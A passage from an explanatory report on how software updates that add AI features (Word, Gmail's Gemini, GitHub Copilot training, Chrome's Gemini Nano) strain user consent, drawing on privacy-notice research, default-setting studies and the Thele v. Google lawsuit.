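Mistaken beliefs can also make people too suspicious. In November 2024, a post on X by an account called nixCraft set off a wave of claims that Microsoft was training AI on people's Word and Excel documents. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft hits back at claims AI data scraping was sneakily turned on*, nixCraft warned that a setting called Optional Connected Experiences was on by default. To turn it off, users had to go through several layers of menus, from File and Options to the privacy section of the Trust Center. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Denies Training AI on Customer Data Following Uproar* (2024) reported that users described this as a "sneaky" change to the terms of use.

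Microsoft denied the claim on X on 25 November, and two days later a spokesperson called it "untrue". The company said it did not use data from its consumer or business Microsoft 365 apps to train foundational language models. Reuters' *Microsoft denies training AI models on user data* (2024) noted that the setting had been on by default since April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

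But users were right that the setting sends data to Microsoft. In Microsoft Learn's *If the Optional Connected Experiences is turned on in Word* (2024), a member of Microsoft's external support staff wrote that data is "indeed sent back to Microsoft" to provide and improve services such as spell check and translation. Neowin's *Microsoft clarifies it does not use your Office documents to train AI* said that the setting did not pass document data to Microsoft. The support answer is more plausible, since an online translation service has to receive the text it translates. Neowin seems to have treated a denial that the data was used for training as a denial that it was sent at all.

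The rumour also had a basis in what Microsoft was doing with other products. Techzine's *Microsoft denies it's collecting user data in Word and Excel* pointed out that the company had already announced plans to train AI on data from Copilot, Bing and its news site MSN, with an option to opt out. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* said the company would train only on data from people who had told it they were adults, and that nothing would change for business customers. So someone who had heard that Microsoft trained AI on its users' data could easily have assumed that this included their Word and Excel files.

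A year later, Gmail caused similar alarm. On 20 November 2025, the security company Malwarebytes published an article suggesting that Google used Gmail messages to train Gemini. The same day, the YouTuber Dave Jones warned in a post that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" its users. The post reached 7.9 million people, according to PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash*. Google replied on X the next day that it had not changed anyone's settings, that Gmail's "Smart Features" had existed for many years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* reproduces the reply.

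Malwarebytes corrected its article, saying it had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding", as quoted in California Insider's *Google Denies Claims That It's Reading Gmails to Train Its AI*. The settings were old, but Google had recently reworded them and displayed them differently, which led many people, including Malwarebytes, to think that Google was opting them in to training. If a security company could misread the new wording, ordinary users were likely to misread it too.

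In both cases, the best evidence is against the claim about training, but it comes mainly from the companies. Malwarebytes changed its mind after rereading Google's documentation and other news reports, and nobody outside Google can inspect what its models were trained on. Google didn't say in its reply whether smart features process the text of messages to work, and the reply doesn't settle the separate lawsuit over whether Google turned on Gemini in Gmail without asking.

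These alarms probably have much the same cause as the trust of the woman with the PDF reader. Most Word users had never known that the program sent text to Microsoft for some features, so when they came across the setting in 2024, they thought Microsoft had changed what Word did. They guessed at the purpose, and by then the obvious guess was AI training. Anyone who then read Neowin's version of the denial could have made the opposite mistake and concluded that their text never left their computers.

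### Beliefs before and after an update

The argument that consent goes stale assumes that people's beliefs about a program were roughly right until an update made them wrong. Hardly any of this research tests that assumption, because the researchers usually questioned people only once. Seymour and colleagues chose students who hadn't used Copilot. Cuadra and colleagues gave their participants a new device, and Wang and colleagues studied chatbots, which had no earlier version without AI.

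The CSIRO trial comes closest to studying these beliefs, since over half of the people interviewed had worked there for more than ten years and had presumably used ordinary office software for much of that time. But the interviews took place about six months after Copilot arrived, so participants had to recall their expectations, and their answers were mostly about how useful it would be. The interviewers also came from the IT department that ran the trial, so staff may have been reluctant to say they didn't trust Copilot.

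A single survey taken after a program gains an AI feature can't show whether users noticed the change. Suppose that, a year after a PDF reader gained an assistant, half its users thought the text of their documents never left their computers. If nine in ten had believed this before the update, when it was true, then many people had noticed the change. If only half had believed it before, the update may have changed nobody's mind, and the other half would have been wrong about the old program. Distinguishing these cases would require asking the same people the same questions before and after the release, ideally with a comparison group whose version had no assistant. Software makers could run such a study more easily than a university could, because they often release features to some users before others.

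Interviews can also create the beliefs they are meant to record. The woman in the Privacy Cards study who said she didn't care and then objected to a timestamp may already have had that concern, or she may have formed it during the interview. Asking people to draw where their data goes has the same problem, because many have probably never pictured the route before.

Studies of about 20 people can show which beliefs exist, but not reliably how common those beliefs are or what effect they have. Rismani and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested whether understanding a writing assistant makes people more careful with it. They showed some participants a video on how to use the assistant and others a video that also explained how it worked, and planted errors in its suggestions. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the second video contained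 errors, compared with 22% for the others. In the full experiment with 48 people, the better-informed group wrote letters with more grammatical errors.

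## Why notices of changed terms go unread

A notice could have told the woman with the PDF reader where her documents would go. Suppose the maker had emailed her in the week of the 2025 update, under the heading "We've updated our privacy policy", with a link to the new text. The email would have corrected her belief only if it reached her and she opened, read, understood, remembered and acted on it. Some people drop out at every stage. If 70% of users got through each of the six, only about 12% would get through them all. Researchers have mostly measured the stages one at a time, with different people and documents, so the real figure is unknown.

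### Delivering and opening the notice

Companies don't promise a notice for every change. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, as of 6 November 2025. All six companies reserved the right to change their terms and promised 30 days' notice, during which a customer could accept the new terms or leave. All six also reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. A company that changed the model behind a feature might therefore never email its customers, provided the old terms still covered the change.

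*Decoding the Digital Fine Print* (Narayanan, 2024) looked at 86 generative AI companies and found no terms of service on the websites of 22. Of the other 64 companies, 17 had undated terms, so a returning customer couldn't tell whether anything had changed. In 44 cases, the terms didn't explain how the company handled customers' data, although some of these companies may have covered this in a separate privacy policy.

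In the best-known study of whether people open and read privacy policies, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fake social network. A "quick join" option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which IBTimes UK reported was 7,977 words long. That is enough time to read about 4% of it at a normal speed.

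Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though reading them properly would have taken at least 15 minutes. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. As Jeff Sovern quotes the clause, users without children would stay bound until 2050. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms.

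Students trying out a website for a class had little at stake and might read more carefully before opening a bank account. But someone who gets an update notice has even less reason to read it, because she already uses the program and it works. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read terms and policies when companies changed them.

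### Understanding, remembering and acting

Researchers often measure how hard a policy is to read with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which converts word and sentence length into an American school grade. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) put the median policy at grade 13.2 in 2019, which is college level. The formula doesn't measure vagueness. "We may share information with partners" scores at about the sixth grade but doesn't identify the partners. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", in about three quarters of the sentences in AI companies' 2025 policies.

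Even trained readers disagree about these documents. Pandit and colleagues had two people, who had practised on other terms, answer the same 59 questions about each service's terms. They disagreed on 86 of 354 questions, or about one in four. In 57 cases one reported information that the other did not, and in 29 they reported different things.

The woman has to remember the 2018 policy to see what is new in the 2025 one, and she has to remember the notice of change when she later presses "Summarise". Researchers test the second kind of memory by asking people to recall what they read or chose. Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, in *Bolder is Better*, put short notices into a made-up fitness app and later asked people what the notices had told them. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarises the result as showing that users rarely read notices that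 sit behind links. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested cookie consent boxes, some of which had a default button that accepted everything at once. People who saw that button agreed to more uses of their data and were worse at recalling what they had agreed to.

The last stage, opting out, is the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of letting companies train on their data. Some of the others had probably never heard of the option, but some presumably knew about it and didn't mind.

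### Clicking out of habit

People respond less to a message the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it outside the laboratory. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three of its apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time, and had passed a quiz on those four.

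The 102 students who took part for long enough saw about five warnings a day. At the start they rejected 87% of the apps they were supposed to reject, and by the end only 64%. The figure fell to 55% for students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% for those whose warnings kept changing appearance. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that rejections may also have declined because nothing bad ever happened to students who ignored a warning. But that was true of both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them.

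A notice of changed terms doesn't arrive five times a day, and attention partly recovers after a break. In a separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found some recovery overnight. The woman would hardly tire of one email a year from the maker of her PDF reader, but that email resembles hundreds of other messages. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* suggests that people who learn to ignore warnings in one place may ignore similar ones elsewhere. *Trained to accept?* offers some evidence for this. In its field experiment on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, people accepted a consent box more blindly the more it looked like a licence agreement.

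*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that most quantitative studies find people dismiss privacy and security messages too often. Some researchers blame habituation, and others think people misunderstand the message or the system behind it.

### Longer policies and frequent revisions

Amos and colleagues collected 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, using Internet Archive copies that go back more than two decades. The median policy grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. More than a fifth of the sites linked to at least one other policy.

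The biggest wave of changes to privacy policies came in 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Policies that used the regulation's vocabulary that spring grew by an average of 136 lines, compared with 15 for the others. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covers 1996 to 2021, also found that policies became harder to read, particularly around the time of new privacy laws. By requiring companies to disclose more, these laws have probably made people less likely to read each disclosure.

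AI companies' policies are longer still. Tao and colleagues gathered 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, and their median reading grade reached 15.7 in 2025. They found 3,463 sentence-level edits between successive versions, most often in passages on data collection. Revisions often coincided with product launches.

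Some of these edits changed where people's data went. In December 2024 the French company Mistral added two recipients, in the contextual integrity sense, of what its users type: Black Forest Labs, which generates images, and Brave, which runs a search engine. To find the change, a user would have had to compare the new version with the old one.

Assistants added to existing software pose a further difficulty, because their makers often use one set of terms for many products. Pandit and colleagues could not work out which parts of Google's and Microsoft's terms applied only to the AI services. Copilot's link to its terms led to a marketing page.

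### A year of updates

Notice and consent relies on people reading privacy policies, and McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long that would take. The median policy among 75 popular websites was 2,514 words long, or ten minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year (range 181 to 304), or 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people then spent online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but 244 is the figure in its table and the one that fits its arithmetic.) Skimming the policies for specific answers would still take 154 hours a year, based on a test with 212 people.

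The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate because the researchers had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly data. The total is unrealistic even for Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living. "I do not spend 244 hours per year reading privacy policies," she said in a talk reported in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017).

That sum covers a first reading at every site, whereas an update concerns people who have already agreed. To estimate the burden of updates, suppose someone has 95 apps, the average Vance and colleagues give for Android users in 2014. Assume that 85 of them change their policies once a year and that those policies have the median length Amos and colleagues found for 2019. Assume also that the other ten have gained AI assistants, and that their policies are as long as those of AI companies and are revised as often. In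 Tao and colleagues' data, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each produced about five new versions a year.

| Services | Number | Updates a year, each | Minutes per update | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apps | 85 | 1 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Apps with AI assistants | 10 | 5 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Total | 95 | | | 19.8 |

The ten apps with assistants take up more of her time than the other 85 together. Twenty hours is far less than 244, but it covers only the new text. To find out what had changed, she would have to read the old version too, bringing the total to nearly 40 hours. The total would be lower if some makers used one policy for several apps.

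If every maker instead sent 200 words describing only the change, she would get 135 notices a year and could read them all in under two hours. Length is therefore a good explanation for why people skip full policies, but a poor one for why they skip short notices. They probably skip short notices more out of habit, and because they can often only accept the change or stop using the program.

### The people who do read policies

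Written notices may give some protection to users who never open them, because regulators, journalists and researchers read them and raise the alarm. McDonald and Cranor explain that companies in the United States mostly published policies voluntarily, but the Federal Trade Commission could then take action against those that broke their promises. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, alleging among other things that OpenAI had told users too little. Tao and colleagues found that within a month OpenAI had added explanations of its legal grounds and of model training to its policy. It later published instructions for opting out. Amos and colleagues built a public tool that tracks changes to each policy, and more than 80 companies and researchers had requested the team's data by the time their paper came out.

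But outsiders can only read what companies write down. When Amos and colleagues compared privacy policies with earlier measurements of tracking on websites, they found that the policies greatly under-reported tracking technologies and the third parties involved. Outsiders also concentrate on prominent companies, so they might not notice when the maker of a little-known PDF reader changes its terms.

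Researchers may skip the relevant document even when studying the largest companies. Tao and colleagues studied only Google's and Meta's supporting documents on AI, leaving out their main privacy policies because these cover each company's whole business. That was reasonable for a study of AI policies, but a user of an older product would expect a change to appear in the company-wide policy.

Alarms can also come late and be wrong, like the viral warning about Word's settings in 2024. Outside readers are a good reason to keep publishing detailed policies in a form that makes versions easy to compare. But the woman learns what they find only if the news reaches her, and their reading can't replace her agreement, whatever a published policy may prove in court.

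### Four choices in designing a notice

An email with a link is only one way to tell people about a change. *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) divides the design of a notice into four choices. The table lists the options, from Schaub (2019), and shows where the PDF maker's email would fall.

| Choice | Options | The maker's email |
|---|---|---|
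| Timing | At setup, just in time, depending on context, periodic, persistent, on demand | Whenever the maker changes its terms |
| Channel | Primary (the product itself), secondary (another device or medium), public (such as a sign) | Secondary |
| Modality | Visual, auditory, haptic, machine-readable | Visual |
| Control | Blocking (the user must respond), non-blocking, decoupled (the choice is somewhere else) | Decoupled, if the settings offer a choice at all |

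None of the six timings quite fits the email, because the maker sends it on a schedule unrelated to what the woman is doing. Schaub argued in Spice (2016), *Better Design Improves Understanding of Online Privacy Notices*, that telling someone an app wants her contacts works better when the app tries to access them than when she installs it. A prompt at the moment of use would at least reach the woman while she had the document open. The control option also matters, since a blocking prompt is hard to miss but adds to the boxes that people learn to click away. *Designing Meaningful Privacy* (Feng and Yao, 2021) presents a similar scheme for the choices that accompany a notice, which a designer can build into the notice or keep separate.

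If notices were machine-readable, software could check them for users. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a standard for coding privacy policies so that a program could check whether a website's practices were acceptable to the user. When McDonald and Cranor wrote, popular browsers already supported P3P, but most users did not know what it was.

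## Features switched on by default: Gemini in Gmail and other cases

The woman with the PDF reader deleted the email about the new privacy policy and has never opened the program's settings. This has mattered little so far, because the assistant runs only when she presses "Summarise". But suppose the next update makes the program send and summarise every document as it opens, and adds a checkbox in the settings to turn this off. The maker would then have decided for her and for every other customer who never opens the settings.

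A rough calculation shows how much the maker's choice of default matters. Suppose that the reader has 1,000 users, of whom 400 would accept automatic summaries if asked and 600 would refuse, and that one user in twenty ever opens the settings. If the feature starts on, 30 of the 600 turn it off and 970 people end up with it. If it starts off, 20 of the 400 turn it on. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and neither total is close to the 400 who would accept the feature.

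Defaults strongly influence people's choices even when changing them takes almost no effort. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors, and let them change any preset answer with one click. When the preset answer was "no", 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when it was "yes". Among people who had to choose without a preset answer, 79% agreed. People may read a default as a recommendation, or feel that changing it means giving something up. The experiment also gives some support to software makers who switch features on by default, since the "yes" default came close to what people chose for themselves. But the researchers could know this only because they had asked some people without a preset answer.

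### What consent banners show

The best measurements of how defaults affect privacy choices come from cookie banners on European websites. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. When the boxes for each kind of cookie started out ticked, about 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted all of them. When the boxes started out empty, fewer than 0.1% did. The lower figure partly reflects the bother of ticking several boxes, so it is no better a measure of what people wanted than the higher one. Visitors were also more willing to accept tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

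*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 of the most visited websites in the UK for dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions that the researchers drew from European law: no boxes ticked in advance, refusing as easy as accepting, and consent only through a deliberate act. The researchers then gave 40 volunteers a browser extension that showed them the eight most common designs as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at its edge.

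Forty people is a small sample, and most people care less about cookies than about their letters and contracts. But a cookie banner appears in front of the user, while the setting for an AI feature is usually a few menus away. A larger share of people therefore probably keep the default for an AI feature than leave a box ticked on a banner.

### How Gemini arrived in Gmail

In early 2026 Google began adding more Gemini features to Gmail. People Matters' *Google rolls out Gemini AI features in Gmail, with opt-out by default* reported that Gmail had more than three billion users and that summaries of long email threads and more advanced suggested replies would be on by default for some of them. *Google brings more AI to Gmail*, from heise online, reported that some of the features had previously been for paying customers and that users in the United States got them first.

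On 10 November 2026, Google extended two of the features to adults with a school or work account (Google, 2026). "Help me write" drafts an email only after the user types a short instruction. AI Overview automatically puts a summary at the top of a long thread. Google told users that both would be "ON by default" and that they could disable them.

The features reach only people who have "smart features" turned on in Gmail. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) reports that this older setting is on by default everywhere except the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK, Switzerland and Japan. Outside those places, the AI features are on by default and so is the setting they depend on. Someone who has left smart features on for years because she likes seeing parcel tracking above her mail now also has a language model summarising her correspondence, and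 she may never have chosen to turn on smart features either.

Gmail users can't turn off AI Overview's summaries alone, according to the Google help pages that Alamo quotes. They have to turn off smart features, which also removes the tabs that sort the inbox into Primary, Social and Promotions, the suggested text and replies, and the cards that track parcels and flights. A company's administrator can set a different default for the staff, but each employee can override it. Only some of the more expensive business plans, and a few education plans, let administrators turn off Gemini in Gmail without affecting the rest.

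### Six kinds of deceptive design

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, divided such designs into six categories in its guidelines for social media platforms, finalised in February 2023. The categories also fit AI features fairly well. In the table, the examples for Gmail and Copilot are real and the others are invented.

| Category | What the design does | Example with an AI feature |
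|---|---|---|
| Overloading | Wears people down with requests, options or pages | A mail program asks every morning whether to turn on its assistant, until the user says yes |
| Skipping | Lets people forget about data protection, or never think of it | AI Overview starts summarising threads in Gmail without a request |
| Stirring | Works on people's feelings, or uses colour and size to push one choice | "Your colleagues are already saving time", above a bright "Turn on" button and a pale grey "Not now" |
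| Obstructing | Makes it hard or impossible to get information or change a setting | To lose the summaries, a Gmail user has to give up her inbox tabs as well |
| Fickle | Makes controls inconsistent, so that people can't tell where they are or what they are for | Microsoft has one setting for Anthropic's models in Copilot and another for Claude in Word, and their defaults differ for some European organisations |
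| Left in the dark | Hides information or leaves people unsure what will happen | A checkbox named "Personalise my experience" also lets the maker train on documents |

The Board calls it "deceptive snugness" when settings default to the most invasive option, and treats this as a form of skipping. It reasons that people tend to keep a preselected option even when they could change it, a tendency Utz and colleagues measured.

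The Gmail examples describe a design and do not show that Google broke a rule. The Board's guidelines interpret European law, and in Europe smart features are off by default. Google could also fairly argue that one switch is easier to find than ten. But its single switch controls features that people might well want to decide on separately, such as sorting newsletters into a tab and having a model summarise a dispute with a landlord.

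### Thele v. Google

On 11 November 2025, two Google users filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone affected in the same way, in the federal court in San Jose, California. They alleged that Google had first let users opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and then, around 10 October 2025, secretly switched it on for everybody. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool* quotes their claim that Gemini could then "scan, read, and analyze every email", including attachments. They sued under several laws, including the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which was passed to stop wiretapping; a California law against unauthorised access to computer data; and the federal Stored Communications Act.

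Ten days later, Google replied on X that it had not changed anyone's settings. In its help pages, Google says it split an existing smart features control into two, one for Gmail, Chat and Meet and one for its wider set of office products, and that this did "not alter our underlying data handling practices". Google and the plaintiffs could be describing the same events. If a company adds new tools to those a setting controls and the setting stays on, nobody's setting has changed, but it now does more. The court has not decided whether this happened in October 2025.

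In January 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Gemini accessed their data or that they suffered any harm. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes Google as saying they had not identified "any specific communication of theirs" that anyone accessed, let alone misused. This argument would hold even if Google had switched on the feature as the plaintiffs described.

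Judge Noel Wise accepted it on 7 July 2026 and dismissed the case. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of her own, a requirement called standing. Wise found that the two users had listed kinds of sensitive information that Gemini "could have" reached, such as financial and medical details, but had not identified any of their own data that it did reach. She noted that they had not seen signs that their data had been used, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions.

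The plaintiffs had also asked for an injunction, an order that would make Google change its conduct. The lawyer Vivian Wen, whose firm defends companies in privacy class actions, reports that Wise held they had no standing for that either, because they could remove any future risk "by disabling the feature they say puts them at risk". This is hard to dispute for the two plaintiffs, who plainly knew about the setting. It fits the people they hoped to represent much less well, because people who don't know about a default won't turn it off. They won't sue over it either, so these cases will only be brought by people who know enough to turn the feature off.

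Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint, and they did. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the plaintiffs now accuse Google of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in, and of scanning emails, messages and video chats without consent. The July ruling therefore did not settle whether Google changed the setting or whether doing so would have been lawful.

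### Seeing what an assistant has read

The plaintiffs needed to show that Gemini had read their own mail, and Gmail users have few ways to find that out. EFF's offline test and Magid's method of intercepting traffic don't work for Gmail, because the messages are already on Google's servers and nothing new leaves the user's computer when Gemini reads them.

Sometimes the assistant's output is good evidence that a model has processed particular emails. A plaintiff who had an AI Overview above a long exchange about her divorce, for example, could show it to a judge. California Insider also describes tests by the technology writer Ruben Circelli, in which Gemini worked through 16 years of his email and told him about one of his character flaws. He had signed up for a more advanced paid feature, so his tests don't show what the default does, but they do show that an assistant with access to a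 mailbox can go back many years.

A lack of visible output is much weaker evidence. Targeted advertising, one of the signs Wise mentioned, is a poor test for Gmail. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) relays an October report that Google does not use Gmail content for targeted ads by default, although connecting Gmail to some other Google services can change that. If so, Gemini could read a person's whole mailbox without affecting the ads they see.

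Google's records would settle the matter, but plaintiffs in American courts usually can't demand a company's internal records until their case survives a motion to dismiss, and to survive it they need the kind of facts those records hold. The rule has a sensible purpose, because without it anyone with a Gmail account could sue over any feature able to read email, including spam filtering, and courts would spend years on cases in which nothing had happened to the person suing. A log of which messages the assistant opened, and when, would serve both sides better. The activity log that EFF examined, with its entry for a "Communications query", is much less specific.

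### GitHub's default for training

Google says it doesn't train Gemini on people's Gmail messages. In 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, made the opposite choice about GitHub Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as people type. GitHub Copilot is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in Word and Outlook.

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced on its blog that from 24 April it would train AI models on the Copilot interactions of people on the Free plan and the paid Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. Business and Enterprise customers were exempt, and so was work in code repositories belonging to enterprise customers. GitHub's agreements with those organisations ruled out training, while individuals had accepted its standard terms.

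The data includes much more than the questions people type. GitHub listed the code around the cursor, file names, the structure of the repository, comments and documentation, and whether the user accepted or edited each suggestion. It promised not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning the files as stored. But Copilot has to process private code while someone is working on it, and GitHub explained that it could train on the data processed this way. If a programmer keeps a client's payment system in a private repository and edits it for a month with Copilot on, the stored copy stays out of training, but much of the same code may be used for training as snippets.

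GitHub gave people 30 days' notice in the announcement and in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Together, these told people in the opening lines what would change and named the settings page with the opt-out. This notice was much better than the email that the woman with the PDF reader deleted, though it still depended on people finding it. GitHub also kept the choices of anyone who had already refused to let it collect this data for product improvement.

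Under the new terms, users who don't opt out grant GitHub and its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on what they type and what Copilot answers. GitHub introduced its list of data with the words "Should you decide to participate in this program", but users who made no choice were included by default from 24 April. In contextual integrity terms, Copilot was already receiving the code, but the terms changed the purpose and what the affiliates could do with it. For users in the EEA and the UK, GitHub relied on its "legitimate interest" in developing AI rather than on consent.

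Opting out applies only to future data. A programmer who hears about the change on 24 July and opts out that day has already supplied three months of work. Some institutions with code to protect have set their own rules instead of leaving the choice to individuals. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal plans with university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

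### Running a feature and training on its data

Both companies relied on people leaving a setting alone, but the settings permit very different things.

| | Gemini summaries in Gmail | Training on GitHub Copilot interactions |
|---|---|---|
| What the default permits | Reading the user's threads to summarise them for her | Using her prompts, code and edits to improve models |
| Who benefits | The user, straight away | GitHub, its affiliates and later users, perhaps including her |
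| What she sees | A summary above the thread | Nothing |
| What switching off costs her | Inbox tabs, suggested text and other tools | No features |
| What switching off stops | Further summaries | Further collection, but not the use of lessons already learned |

When a feature is on by default, the user can see what it produces, such as a summary, and may wonder how it got there. Training on her data by default doesn't change how the product behaves, so if she missed the notice, she can't discover the change by using the product. Training is also much harder to reverse. For both reasons, a maker needs a better argument for turning on training by default than for turning on a feature.

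The comparison doesn't favour Google on every point. GitHub users lose nothing by refusing, while Gmail users who refuse the summaries lose tools they may have relied on for years. A feature can also do harm even if it isn't used for training, for example if a summary appears while someone else is looking at the screen.

### The makers' case for defaults

Software makers argue first that the features are useful and that people who never open the settings would otherwise miss them. Google presents its Gmail tools as a remedy for an overflowing inbox. The argument has some force, especially for people who struggle with long texts and may be the least likely to look for a hidden setting. But a program can show people a feature without processing their data. Gmail could show a "Summarise this thread" button above a long exchange and wait for a click, as "Help me write" already waits for an instruction.

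Google could also measure how much people want the summaries. Smart features are off by default in the UK and on by default in the United States, so Google can count how many British users turn them on and how many Americans turn them off. If most British users turned them on, the American default would look like a good guess about what people want. If hardly any did, this wouldn't prove that they dislike the features, because people also tend to stick with a default of "off". The fairest test would be to ask a sample of users to choose with neither option preselected, as Johnson and Goldstein did. A company that releases features in stages could do this within a few weeks.

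The security argument is the strongest of the three, but it covers only features whose absence leaves people exposed. Gmail's spam filter examines incoming messages without asking each user first, and few people would want to be asked. Criminals benefit when a protection is off, and the people who never open the settings are often the ones who most need it. The same reasoning supports automatic security updates. It doesn't support AI Overview, since a person without it simply reads the thread. An assistant that gathers text from many places can also add to the risk by creating new copies that somebody could steal. Microsoft planned to switch Recall on by default but made it opt-in after security researchers objected to this kind of risk.

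Makers also say that defaults spare people another prompt. The app store experiment by Vance and colleagues showed that prompts are a real burden, but the number of them matters. Ten of the imaginary person's 95 apps had AI assistants. If each of the ten asked her once whether to run the assistant on her data and once whether to train on it, she would answer 20 questions. The students in the experiment saw 20 warnings in four days. Sparing people prompts is a good reason for a PDF reader not to ask about every document, but a weak one for never asking at all.

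GitHub's case for training is harder to answer because it concerns the benefit to other people. Its models had learned from public code and hand-made examples, and GitHub said that adding interactions from Microsoft's employees brought "meaningful improvements", including more accepted suggestions in several programming languages. It expects more varied data to help with more varied work. If only volunteers contributed, the models might learn mostly from the kind of programmer who volunteers and give everyone else worse suggestions.

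This is a reasonable worry, but GitHub's evidence comes from the employees of one company. It shows that real interactions help, but not how many GitHub needs. A higher acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure, since programmers sometimes accept code that turns out to be wrong. GitHub could have spent a few months asking individual users to opt in, with the reasons it gave in March, and then checked whether the volunteers' code was too narrow before deciding to treat silence as consent.

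## Features that run on the user's own device: Chrome and Windows Recall

A software maker can avoid many questions about where documents go by running its assistant on the user's computer. If the 2025 update had used a model on the woman's own laptop to summarise and index her documents, she would still be right that they stay there.

Her consent could still go stale, because software can handle data in a new way without sending it anywhere. In 2018, someone who borrowed her laptop could open the files she had kept. After this update, the borrower could also search a record of every document she had opened since the update, including ones she had deleted. Many people would want to choose whether to allow that. Windows Recall keeps a record much like this, while Google Chrome's download mainly adds a model to the computer.

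### A model file in an untouched browser profile

On 4 May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff described Chrome's download in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post on his That Privacy Guy website. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile, the folder where the browser keeps a user's data, for an automated check of websites' privacy practices. A script opened each site, waited five minutes and closed the browser. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse, or used any of Chrome's AI features. On 29 April, while clearing up, Hanff found a file of about 4 GB called weights.bin in the profile. It contained Gemini Nano, a Google model small enough to run on a personal computer.

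Hanff reconstructed the download from a macOS log of every file that programs create, change or delete. At 16:38:54 on 24 April, Chrome created a folder for the model. At 16:47:22 it was unpacking the file, alongside a routine security update. At 16:53:22 it moved the file into its final place, 14 minutes and 28 seconds after creating the folder. Chrome's records show that it had also measured the Mac's graphics hardware and memory, which Hanff says it does to decide whether a computer can run the model.

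Hanff's log covers a single Mac. Other people found the same file, but not every Chrome user has it. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file on one Mac, deleted it and saw it return several minutes later. The file was missing from a second Mac and from a colleague's laptop. The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026), wrote that Chrome downloads the file "in some cases".

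Hanff also objected to the environmental impact. He estimated that one download emits about 0.06 kg of carbon dioxide, which would total 30,000 tonnes if 500 million devices received the file. Google does not publish the number of devices, so the total is only an illustration.

### Google's reply and the off switch

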